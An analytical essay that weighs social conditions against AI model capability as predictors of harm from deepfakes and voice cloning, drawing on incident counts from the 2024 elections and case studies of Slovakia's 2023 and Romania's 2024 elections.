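# Do social conditions predict harm from AI misuse better than model capability does?

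## The question and how it can be tested

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video on request, and it can now imitate a real person's face or voice well enough to fool most people. Between 2023 and 2026 the tools became much better and cheaper, and people in nearly every country could use them. Fraudsters, political operatives and sexual abusers were among those who did. Researchers disagree about whether the amount of harm depends more on the quality of the tools or on the state of the society in which people use them.

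Voice cloning in the winter of 2023–24 illustrates the problem. Anyone with a credit card could clone a voice on ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic speech, according to Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024). A reporter paid $22 and uploaded about ten minutes of speech for GZERO Media's *Hello, yes, this is Scott's AI voice speaking*. In New Hampshire, somebody used the company's service to imitate President Joe Biden in automated phone calls that discouraged people from voting in the state's primary. Up to 20,000 voters received the calls, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. In Pakistan, the party of Imran Khan, the jailed former prime minister, used the same company's tools to produce a four-minute campaign speech in his voice. It drew more than 4.5 million views despite government censorship, according to McKay's *Former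 Pakistan PM Imran Khan Uses AI Voice Clone to Deliver Campaign*. In Indonesia, the presidential candidate Anies Baswedan faced fake audio of a political backer scolding him.

People used much the same technology to try to keep voters at home, to bring a censored politician back into the campaign, and to carry out a smear. The technology alone cannot explain these differences. But the cases do little to settle whether social conditions predict harm better than model capability does, because the users had different aims and nobody measured the effect on votes.

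### Terms

Synthetic media means images, audio, video or text that generative AI has made or altered. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) shows how fast image tools improved by comparing what four of them, dating from March 2022 to November 2025, produced when asked for a person explaining cell division in a university meeting room. Those pictures are synthetic media, and they are harmless because the people in them don't exist. A deepfake is synthetic media that makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not, like Biden in the phone calls. Khan's speech is also a deepfake, even though the party says he supplied notes for it, so the word does not imply a crime. A cheap fake is deceptive media made without AI, for example by slowing down a video or putting a false caption on an old photograph.

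Capability is what the best tools of a given date can produce. For voices, Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which people mistook clones for the real speaker in 80 percent of cases. Availability is who can use a capability in practice, given its price, the skill it needs, its languages and its safeguards. The $22 plan and the credit card are matters of availability. Capability and availability can differ, since a company can keep an excellent voice model private while a mediocre one spreads for free.

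Social conditions are features of a place that exist apart from AI tools, such as polarization, trust in news and officials, the strength of courts, police and banks, and peace or war. They include specific practices, such as a bank phoning customers back before a large transfer. Harm means damage to people or institutions, not the number of fakes in circulation. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) recounts a case that Hong Kong police described in early 2024, in which an employee authorized large transfers after a video meeting with people who appeared to be senior colleagues. Criminals had fabricated the meeting from public video and voice recordings. The harm in this case was the lost money. Marginal risk is the harm a tool adds beyond what people could already do without it, which here means any part of the loss that the criminals could not have caused with a forged email.

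The mere possibility of fakes can also do harm. In 2024, a viral claim held that photographs of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris were fabricated, although the crowd was real and thousands of people had seen it (Atlantic Council, 2024). Researchers call the benefit a person gets from dismissing real evidence as AI-made the "liar's dividend".

A threat model describes who might cause a harm, what steps they would take, and what would stop them. For the New Hampshire calls, it would describe how someone who wants low turnout could use a paid account, a recording of Biden and a telephone carrier to get voters to stay home. It would also identify where the voice company, the carrier or a prosecutor could intervene. AI companies write threat models for their own products, and where they should look for the step that is easiest to stop depends on which of the following views is right.

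### Two views, and a third

The capability view is that harm rises mainly as tools improve. Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, put it dramatically when she compared deepfakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb". Ferrara, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, accepts that fraud and propaganda are old but argues that their economics have changed. A forgery that once took a video editor or a voice actor now takes a prompt, so more people can attempt one, and each of them can produce variants until something works. Banks, courts and newsrooms still rely on checks that worked only because convincing faces and documents were expensive to fake. On this view, harm should rise wherever people can get the tools, and rise again with each improvement.

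The conditions view is that harm depends mainly on where and among whom people use AI tools. The communication researchers Simon and Altay (2025) defend this view for elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, arguing that older sources of influence overshadowed AI in the 2024 votes. They also published part of their reasoning as an article, *Generative AI and elections*. For a fake to have an effect, they argue, somebody must make it, people must see it, and it must persuade them. AI makes fakes cheaper to make, but false stories were already abundant and attention is scarce. The people who consume many of these stories seek them out because they fit what those people already believe. Higher quality adds little, because cheap fakes are already "good enough" and a poor clip from the BBC is more persuasive than a perfect one from a stranger. If Simon and Altay are right, harm should differ widely between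 places with the same tools, and it should change little when the tools improve in a place where politics stay the same.

The weak point in this argument is the claim that AI can hardly make a source look more trustworthy. A cloned voice does that when the source is a person. The Hong Kong employee trusted the colleagues on the screen and was not looking for false stories, and the fraud only had to deceive one person. Simon and Altay limit *Don't Panic (Yet)* to elections in broadly democratic systems. The idea that demand drives misinformation is strongest there, because a fake has to persuade a large audience. Whether it also applies to fraud or sexual abuse is a separate question.

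Capability and conditions may also multiply each other. If they only added up, a better tool would bring the same extra harm everywhere. If they multiply, a tool twice as effective might raise harm from 1 to 2 in a calm country and from 10 to 20 in one with conditions ten times worse. Simon and Altay come close to conceding this when they allow that AI content could matter more where few other messages circulate, though they doubt it would be more effective than authentic content or older kinds of fake even there. Ferrara's argument is similar, because the checks that AI is supposed to defeat are institutional, and some institutions have stronger checks than others.

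### Comparing places, comparing dates

One way to test these predictions is to compare places at the same date, when the available tools are nearly the same. If harm differs widely between countries whose residents could buy the same subscription, something other than the tool explains the difference. The comparison cannot show that tools are unimportant, because it holds them nearly constant and the harm might still depend on them.

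AI use also differs widely between countries. Bengio and colleagues estimate that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Ferrara warns that public documentation of incidents is uneven across regions and that many victims deal with them privately, so a country may have no recorded cases because it lacks people to record them.

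The other way is to follow one place from before the tools improved until after. Language, law and history stay roughly constant while capability changes, so this can show whether harm changed when the tools did. But other things also change over that period, as when wars begin, platforms change their rules or people learn to hang up on scam calls. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025), a think tank, note that generative AI enters already complex processes, which makes it hard to trace a changed result back to the technology.

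American fraud figures show how underreporting can make a trend hard to interpret. Consumers reported losses of $15.9 billion to the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, in 2025, up more than a quarter from over $12 billion in 2024. AI voice and video tools improved greatly over the same period, but the figures cover all fraud, with or without AI, and most victims never report. The agency estimates that the true cost for 2024 was as high as $195.9 billion, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. On that estimate, consumers reported about 6 percent of their losses. If that share had risen to about 8 percent in 2025, reported losses would have grown this much even if actual losses had stayed the same.

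A comparison in which only social conditions or only model capability varies tends to make that factor look more important. To test whether the two factors amplify each other, a researcher needs to follow several places over the same years and see whether better tools did more damage where conditions were worse.

### What people count

Either test needs a measure of harm, and researchers use several. Some count how many fakes are made. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents in which monthly reports involving generated content have risen steeply since 2021. Others count how many people have seen fakes, and 15 percent of British adults say they have come across deepfake pornography. Laboratory studies, like the one on cloned voices, test whether people believe a fake. Damage is the hardest to count, and the best figures come from surveys. In one survey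 of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2 percent said that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. Bengio and colleagues collect all of this evidence.

A high number on one measure does not imply a high number on the next. Most fakes get very few views, and many viewers don't believe them. Harm can also occur when nobody believes a fake. A sexual deepfake humiliates its target even when everyone knows it is fake, and liars can dismiss real evidence as fake (the "liar's dividend") even when no fake exists.

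Bengio and colleagues point out that most of the evidence on harm from fake content comes from incident databases rather than population surveys. A fake enters a database when somebody notices and publicizes it. The entry shows that the fake existed, but usually little about how many people saw it, believed it or lost anything because of it. A robocall that nobody heeded counts the same as one that kept many voters home. Fraud victims often keep quiet out of embarrassment or fear of further harm, so some of the worst damage is never recorded. Cheaper tools also raise the number of fakes almost by definition, so a chart of incidents will nearly always appear to support the capability view.

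### Where the conditions view comes from

The view that harm depends on social conditions is older than current AI tools. In *Resilience to Online Disinformation*, Humprecht, Esser and Van Aelst (2020) asked why false stories spread more in some democracies than in others. They treated resilience as a trait of countries rather than individuals. In a resilient country, disinformation reaches few citizens, and those it reaches are less inclined to support it or pass it on. They named seven conditions that weaken resilience. Two are political. Polarization leads people to believe whatever flatters their side, and populist rhetoric leads them to distrust experts and the press. Three concern the media. Low trust in news sends people to alternative outlets, weak public broadcasting leaves them less informed, and fragmented audiences mean that corrections miss the people who saw the falsehood. Two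 are economic. A large advertising market makes false stories profitable, and heavy social media use speeds their spread.

The study scored 18 Western democracies on these conditions and grouped them with a clustering procedure. Canada and the northern and western European countries were resilient. Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain formed a polarized group, and the United States, the most vulnerable, was in a group of its own. Humprecht concluded in a piece for Media@LSE that technology-driven developments can have different effects in different countries.

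The seven conditions together accounted for 83 percent of the variation between countries in how many people said they had seen made-up stories in the past week. But there were only 18 countries, and seven conditions unrelated to the outcome would account for about 41 percent on average by chance. Only trust in news, social media use and market size independently predicted exposure. Polarization and shared audiences had the opposite association from the one expected, which the researchers attribute to the survey question, since people taken in by a false story will not report having seen one. When they instead used experts' ratings of disinformation by governments and parties, both associations ran in the expected direction, but the share of variation explained fell to 40 percent. The study also predates cheap voice cloning. It measures fakes seen and compares countries at one date, so it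 cannot show what happens when the tools improve.

Later tests have supported part of the framework. In a follow-up on willingness to spread disinformation in six countries, Humprecht, Esser and colleagues found that most protective factors varied by country, but heavy social media use, alternative media and support for populist parties mattered across countries. Boulianne, Tenove and Buffie (2022), in *Complicating the Resilience Model*, surveyed people in the United States, Canada, Britain and France in February 2021. Social media use was associated with more awareness of, exposure to and sharing of misinformation. Neither trust in national news nor use of the public broadcaster protected people. The survey compared individuals, so it could have missed a broadcaster's effect on the standard of a whole country's news.

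*Disinformation Resilience in Backsliding Democracies* (Peißker, Cowburn and Klinger, 2025) revises the original framework and extends it to Czechia, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia. Poland had the highest trust in media of the four, which the original framework would score as a strength. But its governing party had turned the state broadcaster into a mouthpiece, and trusting such a channel is a weakness. The paper therefore adds a measure of media capture, meaning control of news outlets by political elites, which puts Poland and Hungary in a group of their own. The regression supports this change less clearly than the cases do. Higher scores on the capture measure mean a freer press, so the coefficients imply that the link between trust and lower exposure to disinformation is strongest where capture is worst, which is the reverse of the paper's conclusion. With ten predictors and 20 countries,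 either pattern could be noise. The Polish case is still enough to show that trust in news cannot count as protection until one knows who controls the news.

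## AI fakes counted across the 2024 elections

More than 60 countries voted in 2024, and people in most of them could use much the same AI image and voice tools, so the elections allow a comparison between countries. If social conditions predict harm better than model capability does, AI fakes should have done the most damage where politics was already polarized or institutions were weak. Several groups counted the fakes, but they used different definitions and relied mostly on press reports.

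### Incidents in fifty countries

The broadest count is in *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), from the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a science organization based in Switzerland. It covers all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. The researchers searched media reports for political uses of generative AI and found 215 incidents, with at least one in four-fifths of the countries. Candidates and parties were behind 25 percent of the incidents, foreign actors 20 percent and others 9 percent. The remaining 46 percent had no known source.

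IPIE set out to record every reported political use of AI, so an incident need not be a fake or do any damage. Farooq and de Vreese (2024) report in *Generative AI and Disinformation in 2024 Elections* that politicians in India cloned their own voices to address voters in languages they do not speak. *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, a paper from the global civil society alliance CIVICUS, reports that 38 percent of the incidents involving national parties and candidates were beneficial, yet it calls all 215 incidents deepfake disinformation.

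IPIE reports that 69 percent of the incidents, or about 148, "were described as having a harmful role in the election". In its press release, IPIE (2025) uses "cataloged as" and "portrayed as" for the same figure, and concedes that any technology's effect on a particular election is difficult to measure. The figure therefore records how people described the incidents. Reporters also have more reason to write about an alarming fake than about a translated speech, which pushes the share up. Nobody has shown that the 148 incidents changed any votes.

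### Which countries had the most

CIVICUS gives some of IPIE's country totals. India and the United States had 30 incidents each, and six other countries had at least ten each. These eight of the 50 countries therefore account for at least 120 of the 215 incidents.

The United States fits the view that social conditions predict harm, since Humprecht and colleagues rated it the most vulnerable of their 18 democracies. The countries with the fewest incidents are harder to reconcile with it. Belgium and Finland, which belong to their resilient group, had very few incidents, but so did Madagascar, Mauritania and Mozambique, which are much poorer and have weaker institutions. The countries with no recorded incident were mostly small.

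Country size and press coverage explain this ranking about as well as politics does. CIVICUS suggests that some counts are low because of limited press coverage (the problem Ferrara warned of), low internet use, and state limits on expression. All of these are more common in poor or authoritarian countries, so a count based on press reports will make weakly governed countries look safer than they are.

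The German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) had this problem when it ran similar news searches for six countries. It found the most articles and incidents for the United States and the fewest of both for South Africa. DGAP's *AI/Democracy Initiative* acknowledges that newspapers favor large, well-publicized incidents and often miss those that occur only on social media.

Closer searches also find more cases. DGAP's *India* reports 62 AI cases in 1,536 articles from the first half of 2024, twice IPIE's number for the country. In South Korea, where a new election law banned campaign deepfakes, at least 129 were detected before the 2024 legislative election, according to the AI Incident Database's *Information manipulation actors*. No country in IPIE's database has more than 30 cases. A law against campaign deepfakes gives officials a reason to look for them, so a country that acts against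 the problem may appear to have more of it. Brazil held only local elections in 2024, which IPIE did not cover. IVADO's *AI in the Ballot Box* (2025) cites a Digital Forensic Research Lab study that found local politicians or their supporters used AI at least 75 times in the six months before the vote.

Some of these gaps come from different definitions of what to count, since one incident may include several images. But when two counts for the same country differ by a factor of two to four, a similar difference between two countries is weak evidence about their politics.

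The definition also determines how common the problem seems. In May 2024, Britain's Alan Turing Institute found AI interference in 19 of the 112 national elections held since January 2023, or 17 percent, according to the technology news site TechInformed. IPIE, which counted any reported use, found it in 80 percent of countries. The Observatory of Ethics in Artificial Intelligence of Catalonia found malicious uses in almost half of the world's countries in 2024, according to Diari Catalunya's *Malicious AI use in elections affects almost half of the world's countries*. The observatory's director said the study did not examine whether the fakes had changed any result.

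### Viral cases in Britain, France and the EU

In June and July 2024, the Turing Institute counted only AI disinformation and deepfakes that went viral, leaving out the many fakes that did not spread widely. IET (2024), a British engineering institution, reported that the institute confirmed 16 cases in the British general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, its researcher Sam Stockwell told the British Parliament that the team had found no conclusive evidence that such content meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. He gave two reasons. There was little AI content compared with false statements by influencers and politicians, and the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them.

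Older methods played a larger part than AI fakes in Britain. *AI disinformation* (The Strategist, 2024), by the institute's researchers, reports that networks of automated accounts spammed posts with thousands of fake comments, mostly without AI-generated material. A Russian-linked operation called CopyCop used chatbots to rewrite real news stories to suit its aims. Many of the articles still contained the operators' prompts and attracted little engagement, though Russian influencers spread some of them to tens of thousands of users.

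The institute did find other kinds of harm. Online harassment of politicians rose after fakes of them appeared. Several female politicians were depicted in deepfake pornography and said it distressed them, and IVADO records the same abuse of five female candidates in Brazil. One British candidate received abuse because his profile picture looked edited and people wrongly concluded that he did not exist. These harms can occur without changing anyone's vote, so a study of election results would not detect them.

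Britain is also in the group that Humprecht and colleagues classed as resilient, so the conditions view predicts little damage there. The low British count fits both that view and a general skepticism about AI, so it doesn't favor either.

### What the fakes would have cost without AI

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan asked what AI had added to each fake in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They took all 78 cases from WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections and sorted them by intent. They found no intent to deceive in 39 cases. Candidates or supporters used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, and in 19 of these they apparently wanted only to improve their material. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters.

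Kapoor and Narayanan first wrote that most of the AI use was not deceptive, and later corrected this to half. Four of the 39 deceptive cases were financial scams that used fake videos of politicians. Without these scams, 39 of the remaining 74 cases, or 53 percent, were not deceptive.

For each deceptive case, they estimated that hiring a Photoshop expert, a video editor or a voice actor to make similar content would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. One video in the database used a hired actor and no AI. The Biden robocalls played a fixed recording, which an impersonator could have made.

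This estimate of marginal risk in money is convincing for a campaign or a foreign intelligence service, which can easily spend a few hundred dollars. It is less convincing for amateurs. Members of the public made most of the viral AI fakes in Britain, and many said they were joking or trolling. Few of them would have paid a voice actor, who might also refuse the job or talk about it afterwards. Kapoor and Narayanan exempt scams from their argument because a more sophisticated video could make a scam more convincing.

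### Seven cheap fakes for every AI fake

People kept using older methods to make fakes, as we would expect if AI added little. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the News Literacy Project, an American education group, which found seven times as many cheap fakes as AI fakes in the US election. An Indian fact-checker reviewed about ten times as many cheap fakes and conventional edits as deepfakes, and in Bangladesh the ratio was more than twenty to one. In one Indian video, an editor cut the word "not" from opposition leader Rahul Gandhi's statement that Narendra Modi would not win, so Gandhi seemed to predict his opponent's victory.

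Other counts were also low. The News Literacy Project's *News literacy takeaways from the Misinformation Dashboard* covers 941 pieces of false content, and VICE reports that about 6 percent of the project's examples involved generative AI. According to CIVICUS, Meta, which owns Facebook, said generative AI accounted for less than 1 percent of the misinformation that fact-checkers had reviewed on its platforms.

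Fact-checkers probably miss a larger share of AI fakes than of cheap fakes, because an old photograph with a false caption is easier to trace than a cloned voice. But even if they caught every cheap fake, they would have had to miss 95 percent of AI fakes in Bangladesh, and about 86 percent in the United States, for AI fakes to have been as common as cheap fakes.

Private messages are a more serious gap, because neither reporters nor fact-checkers can search them. A WhatsApp helpline in India provides a partial check. Meta and a coalition of Indian fact-checkers opened it before the 2024 election so that people could send in suspicious items. Most of the manipulated content they sent was made with simple methods, according to BusinessWorld's *'Cheapfakes', not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*. But people only send in what they already suspect, so the most convincing AI fakes would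 be the least likely to be sent in.

These ratios cover only the fakes that people noticed. They would understate AI's role if a typical AI fake did much more damage than a typical cheap fake, and none of the counts compares the damage from each.

### Demand and supply

Much like Simon and Altay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that cheap fakes persist because the existing supply already meets the demand for false stories. AI has cut the cost of producing fakes to nearly zero for partisans, foreign states and people who earn money from clicks, but it does little to cut the cost of distributing them. Another fake is also unlikely to persuade opponents, who distrust the message however realistic it looks.

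The argument explains why tools that were expected to flood politics with lies did not visibly do so. OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019 partly because it feared misinformation, and Meta's release of the far more powerful LLaMA in 2023 revived that fear. Kapoor and Narayanan know of no large-scale persuasion of voters with either model. This comparison over time, which the 2024 counts cannot provide, favors the view that social conditions predict harm better than capability does. The evidence is weak, though, because nobody counted fakes in the same way throughout the period, and good video and voice tools became cheap only towards its end.

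They say their argument may fit best in close, polarized races where the main parties can reach voters about equally well, because demand there is already saturated. This complicates the view that social conditions predict harm, because polarization may lead people to believe more false stories and also leave less for AI to add. Total harm would then be worst in polarized countries, but the harm AI adds might be greatest where voters hear from only one side or very few messages circulate.

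There is little evidence from such countries. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization that supports democracy, argues that developing countries can be more vulnerable because their governments and civic groups lack the capacity to monitor and disrupt manipulation. But it found that generative AI had not yet seriously affected election campaigning.

### How hard voters are to persuade

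Simon and Altay base their broader case on decades of research into political campaigns. American campaigns spent more than $15 billion in the 2024 election cycle, and most studies suggest that this spending influences few people. *Don't Panic (Yet)* cites an analysis of 40 field experiments by the political scientists Kalla and Broockman, which found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, removing political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election made no detectable difference to their turnout, polarization or opinions of the candidates.

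Another common fear is that AI will make messages more persuasive by personalizing them. Simon and Altay cite a study in which text written by OpenAI's GPT-4 did persuade people, but tailoring it to the individual made it no more persuasive. They think older influences, including politicians' own willingness to lie, overshadowed AI in 2024.

The research on campaigns is strong, but advertisements repeat what voters already know about familiar candidates, whereas a forged event can tell them something new. The audio that circulated days before Slovakia's 2023 election, for example, depicted a plot to rig the vote. Stockwell expects a higher risk in local contests, where voters have weaker opinions of the candidates and fewer fact-checkers are watching. An average effect of zero across many campaigns is also consistent with an occasional effect in a very close race. The experiment on personalized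 messages tested fixed text, so it provides little evidence about cloned voices or a chatbot that argues back.

### Better tools since 2024

The Munich Security Conference (2024) offered four explanations for the modest effects that year. Governments and companies had restricted deceptive uses, campaigners feared for their reputations, most voters had already made up their minds, and the tools were not yet good enough for practiced propagandists to give up their usual methods. Effects may be larger in later elections if weak tools or temporary caution explain part of the result. Voters' fixed loyalties should protect them against better fakes too. The counts do not measure how much each factor contributed.

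The tools have improved greatly since then. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) describes disinformation in the 2025 elections that was more sophisticated and harder to debunk, along with scams that exploited the campaigns and attempts to reduce turnout. Diari Catalunya reports that a viral deepfake in Buenos Aires spread the false news that a candidate had withdrawn and endorsed a rival. *Countdown to the Midterms* (Linzer and Harper, 2025) warns against treating the outcome of 2024 as a sign of stability.

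No count comparable to IPIE's exists for 2025. CIVICUS attributes the lack of data to a decline in news coverage, which makes the trend hard to follow. A database that relies on journalists will record fewer incidents when they cover AI fakes less, even if people make more of them.

Sampling posts directly avoids this problem. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin-based group, examined German parties' Facebook and Instagram posts during the 2025 election and found AI-generated content in about 7 percent of posts from accounts of the far-right AfD, more than for any other party. Researchers could repeat that measurement at every election whether or not the press took an interest. But it covers only accounts that parties run openly, and nearly half of IPIE's incidents had no known source.

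## Slovakia 2023 and Romania 2024

We cannot tell from a count of fakes whether any one of them changed a result, so it helps to look closely at single elections. Commentators have most often credited online manipulation with Robert Fico's victory in Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 2023 and Călin Georgescu's in the first round of Romania's presidential election of November 2024. The suspected cause was one AI-made recording in Slovakia and a TikTok campaign in Romania, where the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election.

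### The fake recording of Michal Šimečka

Two days before Slovaks voted, an audio clip appeared in which Michal Šimečka, a pro-European candidate and Fico's main rival, seemed to discuss election fraud with a prominent journalist. Both quickly denied that it was real. *Beyond the deepfake hype* (De Nadal and Jančárik, 2024) links the clip's reach to its release during Slovakia's "silence period", when the law bars the media from discussing election developments. The rule, which predates social media, made it harder for the press to tell voters that the clip was fake but did not stop people from sharing it. The recording apparently circulated widely on pro-Fico channels on Telegram, a loosely moderated messaging app. Fico did not comment on it, but other prominent politicians shared it.

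Fico, who had promised to oppose sanctions on Russia and end military support for Ukraine, won although polls had put Šimečka ahead. A week later The Times ran an article headlined "Was Slovakia election the first swung by deepfakes?", and the case became a standard example in warnings about AI and elections.

### Why Fico may have won anyway

Part of the speculation rested on exit polls in which Šimečka led. De Nadal and Jančárik reply that distrustful Fico supporters were unwilling to talk to pollsters, so the polls probably understated his support. The director of the polling firm Focus admitted a mistake the day after the vote. A gap between the exit polls and the count is a sign of polling error, not of the recording's effect, because exit pollsters question people who have just voted. The clip had come out two days earlier, so the polls would already have counted any voters it swayed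 as Fico's.

The two researchers also point to more than a decade of pro-Kremlin messaging. Since at least 2010, Slovak websites and social media profiles had defended Russia's annexation of Crimea, denied that pro-Russian separatists helped shoot down passenger flight MH17, and cast doubt on the Slovak elections of 2019 and 2020. Later they turned to Covid-19 conspiracy theories and the war in Ukraine. Their audience was receptive because almost four in five Slovaks regarded Russia as their traditional Slavic brother.

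Only 18 percent of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and trust in the media was at a historic low. People who trusted mainstream media were 40 percentage points more likely to blame Russia for the war in Ukraine than those who did not.

Slovak sympathy for Russia goes back to the nineteenth century, so it cannot explain why Fico won in 2023 in particular. More recent events fit the timing better. The government collapsed in December 2022, energy supplies from Russia became a problem, and support for Russia, which had dropped after the invasion of Ukraine, recovered before the vote.

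None of this rules out an effect of the recording. De Nadal and Jančárik plausibly explain how Fico could have won without it, but they do not measure what it added. Over half of Slovaks already believed false stories about election rigging, which the clip depicted. It may have told these people nothing new, or they may have believed it readily, in which case low trust made the fake more effective. De Nadal and Jančárik lean towards the second possibility when they write that it is hard to imagine "more fertile ground for the deepfake". If they are right, capability and conditions would each have increased the other's effect.

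They also disagree with researchers who dismiss deepfakes because few people consume misinformation. Studies that find low consumption cover a limited range of countries and miss private messages. Slovaks, who have little trust in the news, may see more false stories than people in the countries that researchers usually study.

### What would show an effect

To show that the clip changed votes, a researcher would first need to know how many people heard it before voting and whether they had also heard the denial. The harder problem is that people who heard it on pro-Fico channels mostly supported Fico already, so comparing listeners with non-listeners after the election would make the clip look effective even if it changed no votes.

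A panel survey would avoid much of this problem. If pollsters had asked the same voters about their plans before the clip came out and again after the election, they could have compared changes among those who heard it with changes among similar people who did not. They could then have checked whether the estimated number of voters who switched or stayed home was large enough to matter against Fico's winning margin. An experiment could add evidence by playing such a clip to some volunteers and not to others, although the volunteers would not hear it from a friend and would learn afterwards that it was fake.

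De Nadal and Jančárik cite no evidence of this kind. They ask researchers to monitor encrypted apps and to study how politicians and online falsehoods reinforce each other. Without such data, the effect of the recording is unknown, and the claim that it swung the election has little support.

### Călin Georgescu's first round

Georgescu, an ultranationalist, ran for president of Romania as an independent. Polls gave him less than 1 percent at the start of November 2024, 6.2 percent in the middle of the month and 10.6 percent on November 20 and 21. On November 24 he came first with 22.94 percent. These figures appear in the Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024), one of several documents that President Klaus Iohannis declassified on December 4. The service concluded that a coordinated campaign, mainly on TikTok, had secured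 Georgescu's win.

The Constitutional Court had ordered a recount of nearly nine million ballots and validated the first round on December 2, according to IFES, a foundation that supports election authorities. On December 6, two days after the documents came out, it annulled the entire election. The runoff was two days away and Romanians abroad were already voting. Dobrescu (2025) explains in *Annulment of the electoral process* that the court found that one candidate had received preferential treatment on social media, that his promotional material lacked legally required labels, and that his declared budget of zero contradicted the intelligence documents. The court also cited the "non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence".

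Many commentators questioned whether the ruling was legal because it overturned the court's own decision and came so late, according to *Romania* (2024), from the Polish research center OSW. On March 9, 2025, the electoral bureau barred Georgescu from the repeat election in May, which led to clashes between his supporters and police, according to Lolomadze's *The digital Trojan Horse in Romania's elections* (2025). Nicușor Dan, who had pro-European support, beat the nationalist George Simion in the runoff with just over 53 percent of the vote, according to EDMO (2025), a European network that studies disinformation.

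### How the TikTok campaign worked

Supporters organized outside TikTok. The Telegram channel Propagator, which opened in June 2024, gave subscribers videos to post, with hashtags and emoji to add. It also taught them to screen-record a video and alter it so that TikTok's checks would treat the copy as original. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate* (2024) describes Telegram as an unofficial command hub for the campaign.

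All this was meant to influence TikTok's recommendation system, which selects what each user sees next. Such a system can treat many accounts posting and commenting about the same man at once as a sign of widespread public interest. According to the intelligence service, a network of 25,000 accounts became very active two weeks before the vote. TikTok also treated the posts as entertainment and did not mark them as coming from a candidate, so they escaped the limits it placed on other candidates' videos.

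Paid promotion also extended the campaign's reach. A South African company offered Romanian influencers €1,000 to share a video. The Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs' *Information Note* counted more than 100 influencers in the campaign, with about eight million active followers between them. A businessman, Bogdan Peșchir, sent money to TikTok users who promoted Georgescu.

TikTok identified 1,183 accounts that used a campaign hashtag in all their videos. Of these, 76 existed only to promote Georgescu, and most of the rest belonged to real people who posted voluntarily. The intelligence service's *Note No. 2 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) reports TikTok's view that the promoters were "coordinated volunteers" who did not use bot farms on the platform. But TikTok later disclosed a network of 27,217 accounts that used a seller of fake engagement to post comments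 supporting Georgescu and the nationalist party AUR, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections* (2026).

### How much of it was generative AI

Neither of the intelligence service's notes mentions generative AI. The Romanian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Analysis of national security risks* (2024) lists deepfakes and AI-written propaganda among the methods Russia uses in various countries, but does not link them to Georgescu's campaign. The court's reference to artificial intelligence may therefore concern TikTok's recommendation system, which is AI in a broad sense and was central to the campaign. But that system ranks existing content, and TikTok had a recommendation system long before image and voice generators became good.

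The notes are weak evidence that AI was absent, because the agencies wrote them within days and concentrated on accounts and money, and because AI-written comments are hard to recognize. But according to the second note, the accounts spread identical messages, which people with a language model could easily have varied. A 2026 brief by EPDE, a network of election observers, describes the shift away from repeated messages as a later one. According to the brief, bot campaigns were low-effort and repetitive before language models, and coordinated accounts now mimic human behavior.

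Romania's prosecutor general, Alex Florența, attributed a larger role to AI in September 2025. Marica (2025), in *Former presidential candidate Călin Georgescu sent to trial*, summarizes Florența as saying that AI had generated much of the aggressive promotion on social media. But in the statement that Lupășteanu (2025) quotes in *Prosecutor General*, Florența is talking about hate speech and incitement, which began to surge "during the first round of the elections" and then grew through AI-generated material. Content that appeared mostly after people had voted cannot explain how they voted, though it could still have done harm by stirring up anger in the tense weeks around the annulment.

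No Romanian authority appears to have published an estimate of AI's share of the campaign. The documented methods were volunteers with instructions, paid influencers, purchased comments and a recommendation system that amplified all of them. These methods would have worked much the same way without generative AI.

### What investigators found later

Evidence of Russian involvement grew. Florența said investigators had identified four companies with clear links to Russia that targeted Romanians during the campaign with bots, trolls and messages aimed at particular groups, according to Romania Insider's *Romania's cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says* (2025). VIGINUM, France's agency for countering foreign digital interference, concluded that somebody had manipulated TikTok's algorithm in Georgescu's favor. But Ernst adds in *French institute VIGINUM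 releases report on digital interference in Romania's presidential elections* that companies with ties to Ukraine had paid some of the influencers.

The sums attributed to Peșchir fell as the case progressed. The intelligence service had put his donations on TikTok at over a million euros. After police arrested him in March 2025, prosecutors alleged $879,000 in bribes to voters, according to VSquare, a network of investigative journalists. The indictment of October 2026 alleges about $290,000, mostly in 868 virtual gifts to 105 TikTok users and the rest in cryptocurrency, as Pirv (2026) reports in *Bogdan Peșchir a fost trimis în judecată pentru coruperea alegătorilor*. According to transcripts in Mediafax's *Le-am dat șah-mat la TikTok. Punem președinte nou* (2026), Peșchir said he had money and methods for taking pro-Georgescu livestreams to the top of TikTok's rankings. Promoters also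 diverted a campaign for a rival, Nicolae Ciucă, to support Georgescu, according to Buciu (2026) in *Stenograme*. No court has yet ruled on the charges against Peșchir.

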